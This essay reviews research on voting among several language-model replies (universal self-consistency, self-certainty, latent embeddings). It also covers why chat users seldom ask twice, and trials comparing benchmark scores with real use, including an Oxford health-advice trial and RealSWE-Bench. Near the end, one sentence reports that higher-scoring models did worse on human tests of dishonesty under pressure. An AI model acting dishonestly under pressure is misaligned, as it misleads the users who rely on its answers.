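Two programs that look completely different can do the same thing. To hold a vote, a tester can run all the programs on the same inputs, group those that produce the same output and take one from the largest group. This works well for a database query but is much harder for a website, where the user may not know what the right output would look like.

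People ask Claude for similar things. Anthropic has a category for calculations, but explanations, documents and guidance alone account for 43% of conversations, and a program could seldom tell whether two of those gave the same answer. Personal conversations most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%), and two film recommendations can differ without either being wrong.

### Voting on text that never matches word for word

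Researchers have tried to extend voting to such replies by having a model judge how much they agree. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) had a model write eight replies to a request, then put all eight into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. If six of eight replies about a sore knee recommend rest and two recommend running through the pain, the model should pick one of the six, even if no two of them share a sentence.

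The results for two models of the time, Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, were close to those of a real vote wherever one was possible. For database queries, the real vote counted programs with the same output as votes for the same answer.

| Test and model | One greedy reply | Model picks from eight | Real vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| MATH, PaLM 2-L | 30.8% | 37.4% | 37.9% |
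| Database queries, GPT-3.5 | 42.4% | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L | 62.1% | 67.7% | not possible |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 | 79.8% | 82.5% | not possible |

In this experiment, the models wrote answers to the TruthfulQA questions, and the scores are the share of answers that a separately trained model classified as truthful. Its classifications matched people's about 90 to 95% of the time, so the three-point gain for GPT-3.5 is only moderately good evidence.

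When a model chose the most consistent of eight summaries of a government report, the main measure rose from 38.8 to 40.2. When it chose the most detailed one instead, the measure rose to 42.4. The measure counts words shared with an expert's summary, so it may favour longer texts. But the result also suggests that agreement isn't what makes a summary good. The same is probably true of a complaint letter, where the version most like the others could be the blandest.

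The method gets less accurate when the model has too much to read. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, by Kang, Zhao and Song, tested it with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On GSM8K, the method's accuracy fell from 87.3% with eight replies to 85.7% with 64, while an ordinary vote improved from 89.4% to 91.0%. On some harder mathematics tests, more than a fifth of the prompts became too long for the model. On programming problems, the model solved 19.0% by picking from eight programs and 19.1% by writing just one with greedy decoding. The larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did benefit from picking, improving from 52.1% to 54.5%.

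Kang and colleagues propose skipping the comparison and choosing the reply that the model was most certain about while writing it. For a reply of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

self-certainty = −(1/nV) · Σ log(V · p),

where p is the probability of a token at one step, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary at every step. The result is zero if the model rates all tokens as equally likely, and it grows as the model rules more of them out. Perplexity, a common measure of a model's confidence, uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model actually chose. Self-certainty picked correct answers more often than perplexity on all four tests of mathematics and code reasoning. It also raised the small model's programming score to 21.2% with eight programs and 21.9% with 64. On GSM8K it still lost to counting answers, by 88.9% to 91.0% with 64 samples.

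### Comparing replies by meaning

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, have a program measure the agreement instead. After the model finishes a reply, the program adds six special tokens and averages the numbers the model computes for them. The result is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the reply means. Oh and Lee left the model unchanged and trained only the special tokens, so that replies get embeddings that are similar when their answers match and dissimilar otherwise.

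The system then compares every pair of replies. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between replies i and j, with a maximum of 1, the score of reply i among N replies is

wᵢ = [1/(N − 1)] · Σ e^(2Sᵢⱼ), summed over all the other replies j.

The method selects the reply with the highest score. The exponential gives close matches more weight. A similarity of 0.9 adds about 6.0 to the sum, while 0.3 adds only 1.8, so a few odd replies can't shift the choice away from the main group.

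Oh and Lee tested this method on three open models with ten replies per question. On tests with written answers or code, it picked a reply from the largest group 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 79.6% for the 2023 method. These figures depend on GPT-4.1's grouping of the replies. The method added at most 0.9% to the time needed to write the ten replies, while the 2023 method added 7% to 18%.

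The improvement in the answers was much smaller. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 39.9% to 43.5% for one small model, from 43.6% to 44.9% for another, and from 48.0% to 48.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. With Llama 3.3, the 2023 method found the majority less often but scored higher, at 50.6%, though that difference may be chance. Finding the majority more reliably doesn't help when the majority is wrong. On an extended programming test, Llama 3.3 did slightly worse with either method than with a single attempt.

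Fine-grained versions of majority voting combine several replies instead of picking one. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) describes a method that looks for passages the replies agree on and writes a new text from them. The method resembles the merging step in Kimi's Heavy Mode and adds a similar delay.

A careful user could copy the 2023 method by pasting five replies into a new chat and asking which is the most typical. Users can't apply the embedding or self-certainty methods in an ordinary chat window, because both need numbers from inside the model.

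### Why people ask once

The evidence that few people set up a vote is indirect, because nobody seems to know how often people regenerate an answer or ask the same question in several chats. Chatterji and colleagues classified messages by topic, purpose, relation to work and apparent satisfaction, but not by whether someone was asking again. Their main sample also took only one message per conversation, so if someone held a vote by hand, asking the same question in five chats, it would look like five unrelated requests.

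Few people set up a vote partly because of how chat apps work. Chatterji and colleagues describe the typical exchange as one message from the user and one reply from ChatGPT. A vote requires either a program that sends the question repeatedly or a person willing to copy it into several chats and compare the results. Doing this by hand takes a few minutes for a calculation, but for a two-page document, the person would have to read five versions, or ten pages, to find out which was typical.

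Many conversations also have no single question to repeat. The median Claude conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, according to Anthropic's June report. With five parallel versions, the user would have to read 65 replies, and the versions would soon stop being comparable because the user would respond differently to each draft. For a blog post, correcting the model directly in one conversation is probably a better use of the time than voting.

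Cost and waiting must matter too, since eight attempts cost about eight times as much as one. There is some evidence that people dislike waiting even for one longer attempt. According to The Decoder, OpenAI told WIRED that users on its free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, preferred the standard chat to the reasoning models. But OpenAI also saves money when they use the standard chat, so its account may be incomplete.

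People probably also see no reason to ask again when the first answer is plausible. This is a conjecture, but the ChatGPT data fit it. By July 2025, when a user's next message showed how they felt about a reply, it was more than four times as likely to be positive as negative. Over the whole sample, the ratio of positive to negative messages was 2.7 for technical help and more than seven for self-expression, which includes small talk and personal reflection. One possible reason is that users notice a mistake when a program crashes, whereas bad advice may sound fine. Technical requests may also be harder.

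### Most people keep the default

Choosing a reasoning model is far easier than setting up a vote, since it takes one click, but very few people did it when the choice was left to them. Willison (2025) quotes figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in August 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5. Before the launch, under 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan used a reasoning model on a given day. After it, those shares rose to 7% and 24%.

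The rise reflects the default more than a change of habits. GPT-5 came with a router, software that automatically sent some questions to a reasoning model. Fast Company (2025) took Altman's numbers as a sign that many people weren't using AI fully. That may be true, but someone who wants a recipe or a politer email has little need for a reasoning model.

OpenAI later reversed the change for most users. In a notice of 11 December 2025, it ended automatic switching for free and Go users, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. They got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to choose a reasoning model themselves, as they did before GPT-5.

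Usage differs a lot even among people who pay the same price. In a report on what it calls the "capability overhang", OpenAI calculated that a Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile of usage used seven times as much "thinking capabilities" as the median subscriber. The difference per message was almost threefold, so heavy users both wrote more messages and asked for more reasoning in each. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* explains that the measure counts reasoning tokens, and points out that OpenAI would benefit most if everyone used more of them.

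Claude's users appear to turn on reasoning more often. In work conversations, they enabled extended thinking 31% of the time for tasks from the lowest-paid third of occupations and 34% for those from the highest-paid third. These are shares of conversations and Altman's are shares of users per day, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Claude's users also include many more programmers. Yet only 10% of conversations in the chat app and Cowork ran on Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, compared with 54% of sessions in Claude Code.

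Most people don't pay for a chatbot, so they can't use the subscription modes that run parallel attempts. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million individual subscribers in February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), so roughly one user in 18 was paying. That share may have risen since. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reports that OpenAI expected a cheaper plan, Go, to bring in most of the new subscribers. But Go was one of the plans that lost automatic switching to reasoning models, so more subscribers may not mean more people using those models, let alone parallel attempts.

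### Votes the user never sees

A developer can build voting into an app, so users don't have to set it up or even know about it. For example, an accounting app that reads totals from photographed invoices could have a model read each invoice five times, enter the most common total, and ask the customer to check whenever the readings disagree. For this app, a voted benchmark score would be more informative than a single-attempt score, which would probably understate how well the app works.

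A company can quickly change how its chatbot answers without users having to learn a new setting. GPT-5's router raised the share of free users who got reasoning on a given day at least sevenfold. OpenAI removed the router four months later. Users have no control over such a system, and the company can withdraw it when it costs too much.

Voting on every message would cost far more than the router did. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so generating eight replies to each would have meant about 21 billion replies a day. Hidden votes therefore seem more likely in paid products that do one narrow job, where a wrong answer is expensive and the developer knows what form the answer will take.

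A general chatbot gets a much wider range of requests. Anthropic (2026) studied a week of Claude use in February for an earlier Economic Index report. As The Decoder noted, the ten most common tasks made up only 19% of use on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months before. A company could try to vote only on questions with short answers, but Oh and Lee found it hard to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer briefly or at length. The app could instead write one reply first and draw more samples only if that reply ended in a number or a name. The user would then wait for a second round of answers, but only on questions where a vote was possible.

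## Oxford's health-advice trial and RealSWE-Bench: the same models with real users and realistic requests

An app that uses majority voting can only choose among answers to the question its user typed. Benchmark questions usually contain every fact the model needs, but people leave facts out, ask about the wrong thing and sometimes ignore a good reply. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of this difference by giving the same models both kinds of input. In one, members of the public used a chatbot to work out a medical problem. The other cut standard programming tasks down to what developers type in practice.

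### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right response. Participants read up to two scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. They then chose a response on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought relevant. The list counted as correct if any condition on it matched one that four other doctors had named.

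Three groups had to consult a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full text of each scenario 60 times, with no person in between.

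| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right service 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They chose the right service about as often as the control group but were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

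The fall from 95% to about a third probably overstates the loss a little. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed matched, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed four or five had more chances to be right.

Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab behind the trial, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). This describes the results for naming conditions well. It fits the results for choosing a service less well, because the models chose the wrong service 44% of the time even without users.

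### Where the advice got lost

Some of the loss happened before the model answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

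Participants also left out relevant conditions after the model answered. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, but in fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

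The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two people given the scenario about bleeding around the brain described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of the model's inconsistency, since the messages were very similar. But only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The opposite advice could therefore have come from that missing detail or from chance. Sending each message 20 times, instead of once, would have shown which, and that matters for whether a vote could help.

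### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed it

The researchers also gave the models 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the trial's scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons. That isn't very surprising, as picking from a short list is easier than talking to a worried person. More seriously, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right.

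Simulated patients were no better at predicting how real people would do. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Across scenarios, their success at naming a condition was unrelated to people's, and their success at choosing a service was only weakly related.

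The simulated patients were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one, so a vote over the ten could have improved the result in at most the other four.

Participants in the trial earned £2.25 for acting out symptoms they didn't have, and people in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models also date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. But they already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, so newer models have little room to improve on that task. To help users more, a newer model would have to be better at drawing out the missing symptoms, or at presenting its advice so that people follow it.

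### Later trials with better results

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the first of these is possible. The researchers, all from Google, studied 802 users of the Google Health app who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Everyone talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash. For some users the model had minimal instructions, and for the others it followed a structured interview, asking about symptoms and history, explaining what to expect and drawing up questions for the doctor.

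After the interview, 73.8% of users felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of those who had the plain chatbot. Clinicians who didn't know about the study design rated the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of the completed interview sessions they reviewed and 50.6% of the plain chatbot sessions. New instructions therefore raised both measures by about 17 points, without a better model or a vote. However, users can feel prepared and still be wrong, and Tan and colleagues had no group that prepared without AI. They also got survey answers for only about half of the conversations.

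Users who already know some medicine can gain a lot from a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, the scores were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which findings matter and can judge a model's suggestions. A model may also be able to help more with rare diseases than with the common conditions in the Oxford scenarios, some of which participants could have recognised unaided.

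Doctors disagree about what the public should do in the meantime. Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the Oxford trial, warned in the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. Robert Wachter argued in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that a chatbot's advice is much better than nothing and better than a second cousin's. The trial doesn't contradict Wachter, because its control group could use the internet, so it didn't compare chatbots with no advice or a relative's advice. It only partly supports Payne, because chatbot users often chose the wrong service, but no more often than people who looked up their symptoms.

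### Programming tasks in the words people use

RealSWE-Bench applies the same idea to programming, with rewritten requests in place of live users. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) studied what people type by collecting 718 opening requests from a public set of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They compared these with the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which come from detailed reports on open-source projects.

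The real requests were much less detailed. In 88% of them, the developer only stated the problem, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. Only 5.4% of real bug-fix requests explained what the program should do instead, while 73.5% of the benchmark's did.

Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match. A language model sorted each sentence of the original by the kind of information it gave, and rephrased the text in a casual style. About three-quarters of the new requests contained only the problem, and the rest added some context. One request begins "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the warning message. It doesn't specify how the program should treat two terms that differ only in their capitals. The code and the tests used to check the repair stayed the same.

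All seven models solved fewer tasks. The table gives averages over three runs, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Realistic requests | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% (1) | 45.9% (1) | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% (2) | 43.5% (3) | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% (3) | 41.6% (4) | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% (4) | 44.0% (2) | −5.1 |
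| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% (5) | 40.7% (5) | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% (6) | 36.7% (6) | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% (7) | 30.1% (7) | −4.0 |

The average drop was 6.4 points. The change in the ranking is less certain. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro overtook two models, but it beat Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a point after trailing it by one point. Kim and colleagues found the shift between these two barely statistically significant, and they picked the pair from 21 possible pairs.

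Six of the seven models also cost more per task, by 6.2% on average, because they explored the code more. Users pay for failed attempts too, so the real increase is larger. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cost per solved task rose about 23%, from 5.6 to 6.9 cents.

Success rates fell by an average of 9.1 points on requests to fix a bug and 3.7 points on requests for a new feature. To find out why, Kim and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time for four of the models. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's computer and the additional context lowered the success rate by 1.8 points in total, and removing the description of what the program should do lowered it by another 8.0. The drop was probably smaller for feature requests because they already include a description of what the user wants.

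Casual wording alone made no consistent difference. The original tasks are public, and a model that had memorised them in training should have done worse when they were reworded. This mostly didn't happen, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the drop.

Some of the failures may be unfair to the models. If a request doesn't say what should happen, a model can write a sensible repair that fails tests it couldn't have foreseen. A developer who wanted something else would still have to ask again, but they could do that in one sentence, and the benchmark allowed no second message. Kim and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models of the time, which may be better at guessing what a developer wants.

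### Which of these errors a vote could correct

Neither study tested voting, so its effect has to be inferred from the way the errors arose.

| What goes wrong | Would a vote help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| The request leaves out a fact | No, every sample lacks it | A question from the model |
| The model slips, as with the phone numbers | Yes, if it usually gets this right | Checking the detail elsewhere |
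| The model leans the same way each time | No, and it may do harm | Different instructions |
| The person ignores good advice | Hardly | A shorter, clearer reply |

In the headache example, suppose the person doesn't mention that it came on suddenly, and the model then recommends emergency care in 20% of its replies and rest in the other 80% (these numbers are invented). A single reply gives the right advice 20% of the time, but a majority vote over five replies gives it only about 6% of the time. With more replies, the chance soon becomes negligible.

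If the person does mention it and the model recommends emergency care in 70% of its replies, a majority vote of five replies is right 84% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 98%. Voting therefore helps the person who gave a full description but hurts the one who didn't, and neither person can tell which case applies.

The programming results also give a small hint that repetition doesn't close the gap. For some of their statistics, Kim and colleagues counted a task as solved only if at least two of its three runs succeeded. Under that rule the average drop was 6.6 points, practically the same as before. This is limited evidence about voting, because they used tests rather than a vote to determine which runs succeeded, and three runs are few.

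Even perfect replies would have had a limited effect in the Oxford trial, because participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models mentioned one. If the models had mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, matching their score when tested alone, and participants had still named one half as often, about 48% of participants would have done so, roughly the same as in the control group.

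Repeated samples might help people choose among possible conditions. If five replies all suggest gallstones, and each adds a different second possibility, an app could show only gallstones. Participants were bad at picking from the models' suggestions, so a shorter list might help them more than a more accurate one. This would work only if the correct condition recurred more often than the wrong ones, and the trial didn't test it.

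### A real vote on health advice

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) did test voting, but without live users. They gave each of 45 real cases that people had described in an online community to 22 OpenAI models ten times. The models had to choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and waiting at home.

A majority vote over the ten runs lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on average, with changes ranging from −5 to +4. Most errors overstated the urgency, including 216 of the 217 wrong answers from GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Voting can't correct an error that a model makes in nearly every run, such as sending someone with a cold to the doctor.

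Kopka and colleagues got a better result by taking the least urgent of the ten answers. This raised accuracy by four points on average, and for o4-mini-high it raised the share of correct answers on cases that could wait at home from 48% to 77%. The rule works because it offsets the models' tendency to overstate urgency, but that also makes it dangerous in a real emergency. The set contained only two emergencies, and GPT-5 missed one of them in two of ten runs, or three with reasoning switched on. Taking the least urgent answer would have missed that emergency, which a majority vote would have caught.

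Changing the prompt can correct errors that repeating the same question can't. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, a prompt modelled on how people make decisions raised the models' accuracy from 13.4% to 29.8% on cases where the patient could wait at home. It also lowered accuracy on the two emergency cases from 100% to 98%.

Other models make the more dangerous error of underrating serious cases. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* covers one model's answers to 30 sets of symptoms in Japanese. Reducing the randomness made the answers more repeatable, but the model still underrated cases with serious warning signs.

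### Benchmarks that do track what people prefer

There is also good evidence that benchmark scores do carry over. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared standard benchmarks with people's ratings of chatbot replies and found that most benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. The researchers could also predict the ratings from the scores across models of different sizes. There were five exceptions. Models with better benchmark scores did worse on three kinds of human evaluation, including tests of safety and of dishonesty under pressure, and two other kinds had no correlation with the scores.

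A smaller study, the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), had a similar result. People compared pairs of anonymous replies to 47 questions. The models' scores on school exams correlated with these preferences at 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match, and their scores on word definitions correlated at 0.80. Still, Google's fairly small Gemma 2 27B unexpectedly did better with the human judges than GPT-4o.

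RealSWE-Bench also partly supports this side. Its ranking of the models has a rank correlation of 0.89 with the original, and the best model and the bottom three kept their places. Someone using the standard benchmark to choose between DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 would have chosen correctly but expected too much of either. High correlations are easier to get when the models differ widely in ability, and they are little help in comparing two models that score a point apart.

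The Estonian judges also saw only the finished replies to prepared questions. They didn't have to describe a problem or act on the advice, the steps where most of the problems in the Oxford trial arose. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of audio models, starts from a gap between benchmark scores and user preferences, and proposes giving more weight to the test items that best predict satisfaction.

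Satisfaction may be the wrong target for medical advice, though. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences between how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians thought them more accurate and complete. Tan and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between how clinicians rated a conversation and how the patient felt about it.
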